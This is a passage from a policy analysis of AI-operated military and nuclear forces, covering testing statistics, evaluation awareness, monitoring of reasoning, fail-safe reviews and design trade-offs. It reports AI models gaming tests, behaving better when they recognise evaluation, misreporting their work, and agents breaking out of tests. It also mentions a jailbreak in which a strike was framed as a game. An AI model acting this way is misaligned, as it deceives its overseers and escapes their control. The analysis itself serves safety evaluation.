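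Law-following AI could in principle be a better check than soldiers. If everybody knew that no unit would join a coup, plotters could not create the false impression of support that Singh describes. This would require tests that outsiders trusted, and systems that kept to the law even when a skilled person argued with them. A game story easily got public models to mark targets, which is a poor sign for the second condition.

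A harder objection concerns who decides what the law means. Whoever trains an AI system to judge legality shapes every judgment it makes, and so gains something close to a veto over the commander. Davidson and his colleagues see part of this as a benefit. They want suppliers' terms of service to restrict what governments can do with AI, and see it as an advantage that a government cannot change those terms alone. The Pentagon objected to that arrangement in its dispute with Anthropic, insisting on "all lawful uses". People worried about coups see a supplier's limits as protecting the constitution, while a commander sees them as letting an unelected company overrule an elected president.

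A legislature could settle much of this by writing the rules itself and having independent auditors check the training. Using several suppliers would also prevent one company from holding the veto alone. But a legislature cannot specify every judgment in advance, and where the law is unclear, the training data would still determine how the AI acts.

The objection from deterrence applies mainly to nuclear retaliation. Suppose the military replaced all five crews of a missile squadron with copies of one legal-minded model, and the model wrongly judged one lawful order in a hundred to be unlawful. The copies would refuse together, so the squadron would fail to launch 1 percent of the time. That is nearly twice the failure rate of the human crews in the earlier example, even though each crew member refused ten times as often as the model. An enemy could also try to cause the refusal, perhaps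 by planting evidence that the attack warning was false.

An adversary who believed it could do this might be more willing to strike first. A wrongful refusal matters much less when the president orders a strike before any attack, because the country keeps its weapons and can still retaliate if it is attacked later. The case for letting a machine or a second person block a nuclear order is therefore far stronger for first use than for retaliation.

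### Three ways to restrain an obedient force

A state that wants some check on the commander of an AI-operated force can require a second human to consent, give the AI systems a short list of prohibited acts, or train them to make broad legal judgments. What the systems must do differs greatly among these options.

| | Second human consents | Short list of prohibitions | Broad legal judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
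| What the AI must establish | That both people approved | That the order falls under a listed ban | Whether the order is lawful, given all the facts |
| Who holds the veto | A known official | Whoever writes the list | Largely whoever trains the system |
| How it blocks a lawful order | The official is dead, unreachable or wrong | The AI misidentifies a target | The AI misjudges the facts or the law |
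| How it lets a bad order through | Both people agree, or an exception applies | The order avoids the listed acts | A false justification persuades the AI |

Requiring a second human's approval would demand the least of the AI system, which would only have to check two codes instead of one. It would also have more force than Schlesinger's instructions, because an AI system built to require two approvals would not obey a president who skipped one. South Africa's parallel chains of codes showed that a state can build shared consent into the weapons themselves. However, a second approval makes it more likely that a genuine order is blocked, which is most serious when missiles are on the way. An exception for attacks would reduce that risk, but as the Peters bill shows, a loosely worded exception can let false alarms through. The second person also offers little protection if the leader chooses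 them for loyalty.

A legislature might give AI-operated forces a short list of prohibitions, such as firing on its members, detaining judges or attacking inside the country without a court's approval. Everybody could read the list, and testers could try thousands of orders against it. Like the rule on patently illegal orders, it would leave doubtful cases to the commander. But plotters would choose orders that are not on the list. An order to guard a radio station against terrorists sounds harmless, but the units that obey it may be handing the station to the plotters. Davidson and his colleagues acknowledge that some steps towards a coup are not illegal and would need separate bans.

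A list would also do little in a missile launch center, because the coded order does not describe the target or the reason for the strike. The list would have to apply earlier, when planners prepare the options or when the president chooses one.

Broad legal judgment is the only approach that could catch an unlawful order nobody foresaw. It is also the most demanding, because the system needs the facts, a sound reading of the law and resistance to clever arguments. If the president and the courts disagreed about the law in a constitutional crisis, an AI-operated army that sided with either would be deciding who governs.

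Letting an AI system judge whether an order is legal is easier to defend if the system only raises questions and leaves the final refusal to people. Kehler's response to a doubtful order was to ask the president for more information. An AI system at the command center could do the same, or bring in the defense secretary and a military lawyer. When time allowed, this would delay a lawful order by minutes and force the commander to explain himself to somebody else. This safeguard requires people at the command center who have the power to stop the order. If the commander had replaced them with systems that answered only to him, there would be nobody else to take the question to.

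## Gaining confidence in AI forces that have never fought

Before giving weapons to an AI-operated force, a commander needs good evidence that it will carry out valid orders and do nothing else. Nuclear states already face a version of this problem, because their forces prepare for a war they have never fought. These states have gained confidence in their forces mainly by testing the weapons and the people separately.

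### How nuclear forces earn trust without a war

Each year the US Air Force takes a few Minuteman missiles out of service, replaces their warheads with instruments, and launches them from California towards Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. The flights show whether the missile ignites, stays on course and lands close to its target. Warheads are harder to test, because the United States has not exploded one since September 1992. Scientists instead take some warheads apart each year to look for aging parts, run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and check computer simulations against data from the old tests. The heads of the weapons laboratories report every year on whether the warheads remain safe and reliable.

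Launch crews practice with simulated orders and face regular inspections. The military also screens the people who handle nuclear weapons, and supervisors and doctors can take them off duty for heavy drinking, serious debts or erratic behavior.

These methods rarely test the whole force at once. One exception came in 1962, when a US submarine fired a missile whose nuclear warhead exploded over the Pacific. Flight tests don't show whether a crew would be willing to carry out a real launch order. Screening may remove an officer who is visibly unwell, but it can't predict how a healthy one will respond to such an order.

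New nuclear states have relied on much thinner evidence, which Jeffrey Lewis and Ankit Panda examine in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's book. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have each set off six nuclear explosions. North Korea's first, in October 2006, probably yielded less than two kilotons. In 2007, US and South Korean officials began to describe North Korea's Musudan missile as deployed, but the country did not fly it until 2016, and the first four tests failed.

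Lewis and Panda argue that leaders of new nuclear states decide mainly on political grounds when they have "enough", and treat reliability as a detail. Kim Jong Un declared his nuclear force complete in November 2017, although North Korea had flown its longest-range missile, the Hwasong-15, only once. In 2009 a scientist who had helped direct India's 1998 tests said that the hydrogen bomb had failed, but India's civilian leaders acknowledged no major deficiency. Opponents can be convinced just as easily that a state has working weapons. In 2002, almost four years before North Korea's first nuclear test, US secretary of state Colin Powell said that the country had possessed a couple of nuclear weapons for years.

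This tolerance for doubt makes sense only for the always requirement. An enemy who thinks a missile has an even chance of working may still not risk losing a city, but there is no comparable benefit in an even chance that a missile will stay in its silo until ordered to launch. An AI-operated force might therefore deter an enemy with modest evidence that it will fire when ordered, while its owner would need far stronger evidence that it will not fire without orders. Modest evidence would no longer be enough for deterrence if the enemy found a reliable way to make the force refuse to fire.

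### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a system fails on each trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p were 1 percent, the system would pass 300 trials in a row only about 5 percent of the time, so a clean run of 300 is good reason to think that p is lower. Statisticians call the value of p that makes a clean run only 5 percent likely the 95 percent upper bound:

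- upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

| Trials without a failure | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 percent |
| 20 | 14 percent |
| 300 | 1 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million |

Twenty successful flights would take the Minuteman force several years and would still leave open a failure rate of up to 14 percent. When Kim declared his force complete, the Hwasong-15 had flown once, which ruled out only failure rates above 95 percent. By the same reasoning, the four Musudan failures rule out failure rates below about 47 percent.

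A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials will pass 300 in a row about three times out of four, so a test of that length usually won't distinguish it from a flawless one. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 percent, and testers would need about 470 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1 percent.

A clean record is also weak evidence of future reliability. Suppose a tester starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After n trials without a failure, the chance that the next n will also be clean is (n + 1) ÷ (2n + 1), which is only slightly more than half when n is large. A tester who knows how the system works can start with a better estimate, but then the tester's confidence comes partly from that knowledge.

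The two requirements also need separate tests. A system that obeys all 300 genuine orders in a test probably refuses fewer than 1 percent of such orders. But a system that obeys every message would pass this test too, so testers must also send forgeries. Showing that the system accepts fewer than one forgery in 10,000 takes about 30,000 forgeries, all of them rejected. Even then, the result applies only to forgeries like those in the test, and an enemy will look for a kind that the testers missed.

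Unauthorized action is the hardest failure to rule out, because it can happen on any day. To show with 95 percent confidence that a whole force acts without authorization less than once a century, its owner would need to operate it at full size for about three centuries without an unauthorized action. Nuclear weapons have a much shorter record. As far as the public knows, nobody has used one without authorization in the 81 years since 1945. If each year were an independent trial with the same risk, this record would show, at the same confidence level, only that the annual risk is below about one in 27.

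In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center made the classic case against trying to establish such extreme reliability by testing software. They considered programs that control aircraft, where the standard is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years with one copy of the program. Ten thousand copies running side by side would need 34 years, and testers might have to start again after every repair. Butler and Finelli also rejected combining several less reliable programs. Calculating the combined reliability would mean assuming that the programs fail independently, and showing that they do would take about as much testing as before.

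The argument concerns testing a program without using knowledge of how it works. Engineers often have such knowledge. For example, they trust the sensors that keep a dropped warhead inert partly because they understand the physical conditions that trigger those sensors.

AI systems have one advantage over missiles here because testers can run them in simulation. If a simulated launch order takes a minute, 1,000 computers can run three million in about two days. A force could therefore reach the one-in-a-million bound for each order cheaply, if the simulated orders were independent and resembled real ones.

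Neither condition is easy to meet. Testers who invent 30 scenarios and run each ten times have 300 trials, but if the correlation between results within a scenario is 0.5, those trials give only as much information as about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 percent to more than 5 percent. Adding new scenarios helps more than repeating old ones, but people have to think of them.

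### Conditions that the tests left out

A Minuteman missile fired at Russia would fly over the Arctic, where gravity differs slightly from that on the test route across the Pacific. Engineers can measure gravity along both routes and calculate the effect on the missile's accuracy. They have no comparable way to calculate how a neural network will behave in untested conditions, because they cannot read its rules from its parameters.

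War is full of unfamiliar situations, and even a few of them can make a system much less reliable than millions of successful trials would indicate. Suppose an AI system fails once in a million times under conditions like those in its tests, but one time in ten under unfamiliar conditions. If just 1 percent of the situations it meets in war are unfamiliar, it will fail about once in a thousand times overall, or 1,000 times the rate in its tests. More simulated trials under familiar conditions would not reveal this.

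An enemy benefits from creating situations unfamiliar to the AI, so they will not arise at random. A nuclear war would also damage the systems that feed information to the AI. Half the sensors might be dead and messages might arrive out of order, and testers would have no examples from earlier wars to copy.

Even deciding which system to test can be hard, as Isabelle Williams points out in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, a September 2026 article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US organization that works to reduce nuclear risks. A lock or a radio is a separate piece of hardware, but AI interacts across many parts of a nuclear force and the systems around it. Her examples are intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting. A launch system might pass all its own tests and still fail because another AI system, which nobody tested with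 it, supplied a misleading summary.

### Updates that void the evidence

Scientists understand the designs of the nuclear warheads in service today partly through decades-old tests, which remain useful because the designs have changed slowly. AI models change much faster, and evidence about one version may be of little use in judging the next. Two versions of Claude Opus less than a year apart had sharply different results in the Vals AI tests.

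Strictly, an update resets the number of clean trials to zero. Testers can rerun simulations overnight, but they can't rerun two years of field exercises or a season of combat. They might reasonably give the old evidence some weight if the change was small, but nobody has a dependable way to measure how much a change affects behavior. A few days of further training may leave nearly all of a model's answers unchanged but alter how it treats a rare kind of order.

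Changes made in response to a failed test deserve particular suspicion. CNAS describes an Anthropic experiment in which models had learned to cheat during training. Standard safety training then made them look well behaved on requests like those used in that training, but they remained misaligned on other tasks. If an army reported a failure to its supplier, received a corrected model and repeated the test, the model could therefore pass even though the problem remained.

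Freezing the model avoids this, and nuclear forces have largely done the same with warheads. Existing evidence about a frozen model stays valid, but its flaws remain while enemies study them, and its owner has to go without improvements that rivals adopt. The army would also have to freeze or retest the model's written instructions and the software and data connected to it, because its behavior depends on those as well as on its parameters.

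### Evaluation awareness

An AI model may recognize that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and this can change how it behaves. Human crews also change their behavior, since people behave better under inspection, but missile parts such as guidance units work the same way whether or not anybody is measuring them.

According to CNAS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be taking a test more than 80 percent of the time in some tests for misaligned behavior, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. When Anthropic inhibited the parts of Sonnet 4.5 that its researchers associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often. This suggests, more strongly than the percentages alone, that recognizing the test was partly responsible for the good behavior, though the intervention could also have disturbed something else in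 the model.

The figures come from particular tests of one company's models, and Anthropic has since released newer ones. CNAS expects the problem to grow because reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, appears to make models much more alert to the possibility of a test. The percentages could also understate how often models recognize tests, because they include only cases where the model gives some sign of its awareness.

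Suppose a model recognizes 80 percent of its tests as tests and always behaves well when it does. Of 300 trials without a failure, only 60 then provide information about its behavior in the field, and the upper bound on its failure rate there is about 5 percent instead of 1 percent. Testers could make up for this by running 1,500 trials if they knew what share of tests the model recognized. If the model recognized every test, no number of trials would help.

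A model that has learned to expect tests could also mistake a war for a test, the reverse of what happened in 1979, when a training tape made a test look like an attack. It might treat a genuine launch order as an exercise and only pretend to carry it out, which would be a refusal. Or it might act more freely because it assumes that nobody will get hurt. An enemy could encourage the mistake by making its messages look like test material.

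Better tests can reduce the problem. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations representative of real use and compared the model's answers with the reasoning it wrote first. CNAS reports that the model sometimes knowingly made up facts and citations or claimed to have done things it had not. A military could similarly test a system on recorded message traffic from ordinary days. This would work well for routine duties, but the recordings would contain no genuine launch orders, because there have been none.

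### Drills that pass for real orders

A drill tests willingness to fire only if those taking part believe the order is real. To run one, the organizers have to send an order that passes every check and secretly disable the missile. States have strong reasons to avoid such drills, because if the organizers forget to disable the missile, or the hidden block fails, a crew that obeys will launch it. If this happened once in 10,000 drills, the 300 drills needed to show a refusal rate below 1 percent would carry a 3 percent chance of a real launch, and they would test only the always requirement.

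A hidden block can also fail by staying in place when a genuine order arrives. The drill order is dangerous too, because anyone who can send an order that looks real in a drill can send the same order outside one. Other countries may see the preparations and take them for an attack.

Frequent realistic drills would also change how the crews think. Officers who have turned their keys 20 times and found each time that it was an exercise will probably turn them again without much thought. This serves the always requirement, but it makes it less likely that one of them will stop to ask whether the order makes sense.

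Some of this testing is easier with AI. Testers can copy the system, connect the copy to a simulated launch center with no missile attached, and send it an order it has no obvious reason to doubt. They can then delete the copy and repeat the drill with a fresh one that has no memory of the first drill, which is impossible with people. If the copy cannot reach anything outside the simulation, a failure harms nobody.

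Whether such a drill is convincing depends on details. A simulated launch center may lack the small faults and irrelevant messages of a real one, which could give the test away. Real message formats and codes would make it more convincing, but a thief might find them easier to steal from a test laboratory. Testers have to choose how much security to give up for a more convincing test.

### Learning from limited combat

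Combat has conditions that simulations lack, so an army could start an AI-operated force on small missions and give it more freedom as its record grew. The force might begin by striking isolated ammunition dumps, with a person approving each strike. If it completed 3,000 such missions without attacking a wrong target, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 0.1 percent on its failure rate for missions of this kind.

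Estimating the error rate from past missions works only if the army notices the failures. After a strike on a building, nobody may learn who was inside. If investigators discover only half of the mistakes, 3,000 apparently clean missions support an upper bound of about 0.2 percent on the error rate, rather than 0.1 percent. Human approval can also distort the record, because an operator who rejects a bad target prevents a mistake the AI system would have made. The army would need to log every rejected proposal to avoid crediting the system with the operator's judgment.

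An AI force's success against a weak enemy may not carry over to a stronger one that jams communications and plants false targets. Early missions that go wrong will also kill people, including some who had no say in the experiment. For conventional forces, these risks may be acceptable if the alternative is to send an untried system straight into a major war. The case for early missions is much weaker for nuclear forces, because an army might learn from conventional missions that a model checks codes properly and stays within its target list, but not how it would respond to an order that will kill millions.

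A state could instead run the AI system alongside a human crew for several years, giving it the same messages but leaving its outputs disconnected. This would produce evidence about false alarms under real conditions at little risk, but almost none about whether the system would refuse a war order, because the crew would receive no such orders during that time.

### Proof in place of trials

Formal verification avoids the problem of counting trials. An engineer writes a property that a program must have, such as "no launch command leaves this unit unless two valid codes have arrived", and proves mathematically that the program has it for every possible input. The proof covers inputs that no tester thought of, including those an enemy might choose.

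The method suits the conventional software around an AI system much better than the AI system itself. Engineers can state the two-code rule exactly and enforce it with a short program, but they have no exact mathematical statement of "this order is lawful" or "this vehicle is a legitimate target", so they cannot prove that an AI system judges either correctly. Size is a further obstacle. In 2017 a group led by Guy Katz at Stanford University proved properties of experimental neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 internal units. They could do this because the networks took only a few numbers as input, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. A large language model has billions or trillions of parameters and can receive any text.

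A proof also depends on its assumptions. The guidance program that destroyed the first Ariane 5 came from the slower Ariane 4, whose sideways speed could not grow large enough to cause the error. Engineers could have proved the program safe for Ariane 4 and wrongly assumed that the proof still held for Ariane 5. A proof about a nuclear launch system would likewise assume that the codes are secret and that the hardware matches its description.

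A proven two-code rule would still prevent unauthorized launches through that unit whatever the AI system did, as long as the proof's assumptions held and no other route to the weapon existed. It would not show that the AI system would obey a genuine order.

### Looking inside the model

Engineers would depend less on watching a model's behavior if they could read what it is trying to do from its internal activity, and they have made some progress toward this. Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 suggests that testers could suppress the parts of a model that recognize tests and then run the tests again. A rise in bad behavior would be a clear warning. If behavior did not get worse, the result would be harder to interpret, because the testers might have suppressed the wrong parts and the army would use the unaltered model.

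Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before answering, which makes it easier to inspect. This reasoning sometimes includes an intention to get around instructions, which a monitor can catch. But CNAS warns that training a model to stop producing such statements may hide the problem without removing it. If a military buyer rejected every model with suspicious reasoning, suppliers would have a reason to train those statements away, and the buyer would then lose one of its best warning signs.

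CNAS concludes that for high-stakes uses a buyer should know how the developer trained a model as well as how it performs. Models that learn to cheat in training can become deceptive more generally, but this did not happen when developers told models during training that the cheating was acceptable. Two models could therefore cheat equally often on a test but differ in how far they could be trusted elsewhere, and only the training records would explain why. Suppliers may regard those records as trade secrets, so an army would have to require access in its contracts.

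None of these techniques yet gives engineers the kind of understanding they have of a warhead's safety sensors. They are most useful for finding problems. An army that inspects a model and finds no problems learns less, because it doesn't know what share of them the inspection would have caught.

### Independent fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of whether nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. Williams argues that AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgment remains central, and that states can test the technology adequately.

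Such a review can find out where AI already affects a nuclear force, which tests the owner relies on, and whether those tests were run on the version now in use, though it cannot supply the missing trials. Reviewers from outside the program have less reason to overlook unwelcome findings. They may also notice that two safeguards depend on the same model when the offices responsible for them each know only about their own.

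Few people have all the knowledge the reviewers would need. Williams writes that the builders of the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI. A review every few years would fall behind models that change every few months, so a state would have to require a new review after any significant update. Williams's definition covers accidental and unauthorized use but not a force's refusal to act, so a state that examined only the dangers she includes could approve a force that would not work when needed.

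### What the Pentagon checks now

The US military's record with conventional AI gives some idea of how much checking happens in practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its report *Artificial Intelligence* on October 14, 2026. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI as of February. The uses GAO examined included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

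GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one project each. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, officials on six of the ten projects said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six "responsible AI" tenets, which call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

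The first of these results may be good news, since a team that has identified risks has at least looked for them. The last is more troubling because an army that does not monitor a system in use will not learn from its mistakes or notice when an update or an unfamiliar enemy changes the system's behavior. A record of apparently clean missions would then be very weak evidence that the system is reliable.

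GAO chose the ten projects, so the answers do not show how common these gaps are among all 378 uses. Some projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding.

Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office that is supposed to support this work had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan remained incomplete in April. A council where different parts of the department could share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that gap, four parts of the department had difficulties that they said more cooperation could have eased.

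GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a formal charter and address the staff shortage, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The Pentagon accepted both recommendations but had carried out neither by October 22, and officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization. The Pentagon argues that moving too slowly is the greater risk, but GAO maintains that sound checks help the military adopt AI faster, because soldiers will use a system sooner if they have reason to trust it.

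The problem extends beyond AI. In a separate report, GAO compared the Pentagon's rules for testing weapons with the methods of companies that develop complex products quickly. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that the rules for the programs that account for most weapons spending largely left out those methods, which include involving testers early and testing repeatedly. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five. It rejected one that would have required the Navy's test plans to include continuing feedback from the weapons' users.

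## Design choices, and which failure each one accepts

Testing cannot rule out refusal or unauthorized action in a force that has never fought, so its designers must decide which of the two they would rather risk. Most design choices make one failure less likely and the other more likely. A few reduce both but have other drawbacks.

### Required approval and the power to stop

A person can control an AI-operated weapon in two ways. The weapon can wait for an operator's approval before it acts, which officers call having a human "in the loop", or it can act unless the operator stops it, which they call having a human "on the loop".

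Requiring an operator's approval and giving the operator the power to stop an action differ most when the operator doesn't answer in time. Suppose an operator answers in time in seven cases out of ten, and always correctly. Required approval then blocks three in ten valid actions and lets no wrongful ones through. The power to stop lets three in ten wrongful actions through and blocks no valid ones.

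Real operators also make mistakes, often by trusting the machine. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes flight-simulator experiments in which people used very good but imperfect automated aids. They missed problems the aid did not flag, and followed its advice even when their training suggested the aircraft was at risk. The Patriot crews that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 had the final say on whether to fire. Army investigators found these crews worked in a culture of "trusting the system without question". If operators approve nearly everything, requiring their approval still delays valid actions but prevents few wrongful ones.

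Operators can also trust a machine too little. In other experiments that Horowitz and colleagues cite, people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing each make mistakes. An operator who has just watched the system raise a false alarm might therefore stop it during a real attack.

Some weapons use both arrangements. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, note that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it, may switch between human authorization and AI control depending on the mission. Such a weapon may therefore operate under AI control on some missions even if it is called "human-in-the-loop".

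Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, argue that as systems become more autonomous, people turn from decision-makers into supervisors, and their real influence comes earlier, when they design a system and authorize its use. The essay offers no data, but its argument fits the Patriot case, where the crews' decisions depended heavily on how engineers had programmed the radar to classify aircraft.

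### Locks outside the AI and limits inside it

A coded lock on the weapon works the same way whatever the AI system concludes. It would stop a misaligned system as it stops a disloyal crew, with the same risk that the code won't arrive in time.

Engineers can undo this protection without noticing if they let the AI system handle incoming messages. The system will then hold the code as soon as command sends it, and could use it for a different target or pass it to another unit. A safer design sends the code directly to a separate device on the weapon, so the AI system can aim the weapon but never handles the code.

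Removing the crew from a weapon also removes a safeguard. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a person on board could disable a hijacked system or cut power to critical parts by hand. Engineers can replace that person with a remote cutoff, but an enemy who learned to trigger it could switch off the whole force.

A limit trained into a model can make distinctions that a lock cannot. Once a code has unlocked a drone's weapon, the lock will not stop the drone from firing at an ambulance, but a well-trained model might. Still, a trained limit is a weak replacement for a lock, because the evidence for relying on such limits is poor. Public models dropped their refusals when testers told them that a strike was part of a game, and some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face recognized the limit they were crossing.

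### When contact is lost

A force that loses contact with command needs a default. If it is fail-safe and holds its fire, an enemy can disarm it by jamming its radios or killing its commanders. If it is fail-deadly, the enemy has less to gain from such an attack, but a broken cable or a solar storm could bring the force closer to firing.

The best-known fail-deadly design is the Soviet Perimeter system. Horowitz and colleagues reconstruct it from interviews with former Soviet officers, whose accounts differ in detail:

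- the leadership would switch the system on during a crisis;
- sensors would look for the light, radiation, ground tremors and pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory;
- if they detected one, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff, the military high command;
- if no order to halt came within a set time, between about 15 minutes and an hour, authority to launch would pass to duty officers in a bunker;
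- if those officers decided to launch, rockets would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

Perimeter was therefore less automatic than its nickname, "Dead Hand", suggests. A mistaken launch needed several things to go wrong together, including a human decision. But a single event, such as a nuclear accident near a command center, might set off the sensors and cut communications at the same time, leaving only the duty officers as a check. Some former officials said the system never entered service, while several others said it did.

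According to former officers, the Soviet Union built Perimeter to calm its own leaders. It kept the system secret, so Perimeter could not have been meant to frighten Washington. If Soviet leaders received an ambiguous warning, they could wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. Perimeter could have made a hasty order less likely, even though it made a launch without an order more likely once contact was lost.

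Other defaults fall between holding fire and launching. A drone can be set to fly home when it loses its link, but its operator can still lose it. In 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran, and Iran kept it. In the All-In podcast episode *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael described a more aggressive default from the war in Ukraine. When jamming cuts a drone's link, the drone searches a bounded area for the person it was sent to attack. Jamming then no longer protects the target, and the operator can't call off the drone if that person surrenders.

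Designers can also cut the link on purpose. This closes one route for hackers, although they might still reach the weapon through its maintenance software, but it also makes recall impossible. That matters most for slow weapons. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo built to carry a nuclear warhead between continents, would need more than a day and a half to reach New York at its reported top speed of 70 knots. Two governments could agree a ceasefire while it was on its way, and without a link Russia could not call it back. However, a link that can carry a recall message may also let an enemy interfere with the weapon.

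A default can also apply to the target instead of the decision to fire. After the Cold War, the United States reportedly aimed its missiles at the open ocean in peacetime. Russia also removed the targets from its missiles, but they would reportedly revert to their wartime targets if launched without a flight plan. An accidental American launch would then probably hit water, while an accidental Russian one would hit the United States. Either country could reportedly restore its wartime targets within about ten seconds, so the ocean setting barely reduced American readiness. It protects only against accidents, because anyone able to order an unauthorized launch could probably change the target too.

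### Permission limited by time, place and target

Commanders can let an AI system act without asking but limit when, where and against what it can act. Shorter periods of permission leave less time for unauthorized actions. If the 10,000 units in the earlier example could fire on only 30 days a year, their expected number of unauthorized actions would fall from 3.65 a year to 0.3.

This works only if something enforces the limit. An instruction telling the model to stop firing on Friday is a trained limit, with all the weaknesses of one. A clock inside the lock is much harder for the model to get around. Limits on place are harder to enforce than limits on time, because an enemy can feed false position signals to a weapon that relies on satellite navigation.

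Limiting where a system may operate can also keep it in conditions where it has been tested. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a model trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe may perform worse in the tropics. Allowing its use only in tested regions would reduce wrongful strikes elsewhere, but it would leave the army without the system if war came there.

Michael described the Pentagon as grading its permissions by risk. He told All-In that a laser firing at drones could make mistakes without much harm, but that the military would accept less risk in a densely populated area. The military was developing procedures for each scenario.

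Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a formal version of such permission. She starts from advance care directives, in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they later became unable to decide. An advance control directive would let a commander do the same for weapons that will act too fast, or for too long, for a person to follow.

Before signing a directive, the commander would work through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would slow down fast events, such as a cyber attack, so that people could examine each decision, and speed up slow ones, such as a long undersea patrol. The directive would then record what the weapon can do, the conditions it suits, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also require the system to keep records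 for later review. One of Devitt's examples is a system authorized to use countermeasures against an oncoming attack.

An advance control directive is a modern form of predelegation. It improves on Eisenhower's instructions, which left a man like LeMay much to interpret, mainly by being more detailed. It would spell out the triggers and prohibited actions, and its drafters would have watched them operate in simulation. A commander could not claim to have misunderstood it, and a review board could compare the weapon's records with the text.

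Devitt acknowledges that medical experience with advance care directives gives reason for caution. She cites evidence that they often make no difference to the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and no conversation can cover every combination. War is at least as unpredictable. She also cites the battle of Goose Green in the 1982 Falklands War, where a detailed plan in fixed phases nearly led British forces to disaster. Choosing a narrow directive means accepting that the weapon may do nothing in an unforeseen case, while a broad directive brings back the problem of interpretation.

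Devitt thinks machines have an advantage over patients here, because an autonomous system cannot change its mind or depart from the actions its directive authorizes. That is a reasonable assumption for software with fixed rules, but it was never safe for systems that learn. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests in July 2026 repeatedly departed from their instructions. A directive for a system that learns therefore needs locks to enforce it. Devitt proposes a method but does not test it, so there is no direct evidence yet of how well such directives would work.

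### Refusals kept, narrowed or removed

An army that buys a language model has to decide whether to keep the refusals its developer trained into it. If the army keeps them, the model will still decline some lawful requests and obey some impostors. Removing them, as EdgeRunner's researchers did in an experiment, will make the model obey more lawful orders but also more bad ones.

Removing refusals is safest where other checks are strong, as when a model helps a planner calculate fuel loads and is supervised by an officer. If a model operates an armed drone with no lock and no supervisor, its ability to refuse may be the only thing that can stop it from carrying out a forged order.

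The middle course is to narrow the refusals to a short list, such as attacks on people who are surrendering. Michael's complaint about Anthropic's contract terms shows how hard it is to write such a list. By his account, he told the company about a hypersonic missile and then a drone swarm, and it offered an exception each time. The Republic quotes his reply that "exceptions doesn't work", because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account. His point still applies to any general ban with listed exceptions, since it forbids every use that nobody foresaw. Listing the bans and permitting everything else avoids that problem but allows any abuse the list's writers didn't foresee.

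### One model or several

Using several models reduces the danger of a common-cause failure, but its effect on the two requirements depends on how the army distributes them.

Different models can check the same order, which helps only as far as they make different mistakes, or they can run different units. Suppose each of five models has an independent 1 percent chance of a hidden flaw that makes it fail in a crisis. If one model runs the whole force, the chance that all of it fails is 1 percent. If each model runs a fifth of the force, that chance falls to one in ten billion, but the chance that at least a fifth of the force fails rises to 4.9 percent.

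If an army gives each fifth of its missile force a different model, a fault in one model affects only that fifth. This makes refusal less dangerous, because the other four fifths could still retaliate. But it usually makes unauthorized action more dangerous, because there are more models that could fail, and a fifth of the force firing without orders could start a nuclear war almost as surely as all of it. Using different models therefore strengthens "always" but weakens "never" to some degree. The army also has to test five models instead of one, and repeat the work whenever a supplier updates any of them.

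### The choices side by side

| Choice | Failure it makes less likely | Failure it makes more likely | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator must approve | Wrongful action, if the operator really checks | No action, if the operator is late or cut off | Good evidence that approval can become a formality |
| Operator can only stop | No action | Wrongful action, if the operator is slow | Good evidence that people miss machine errors |
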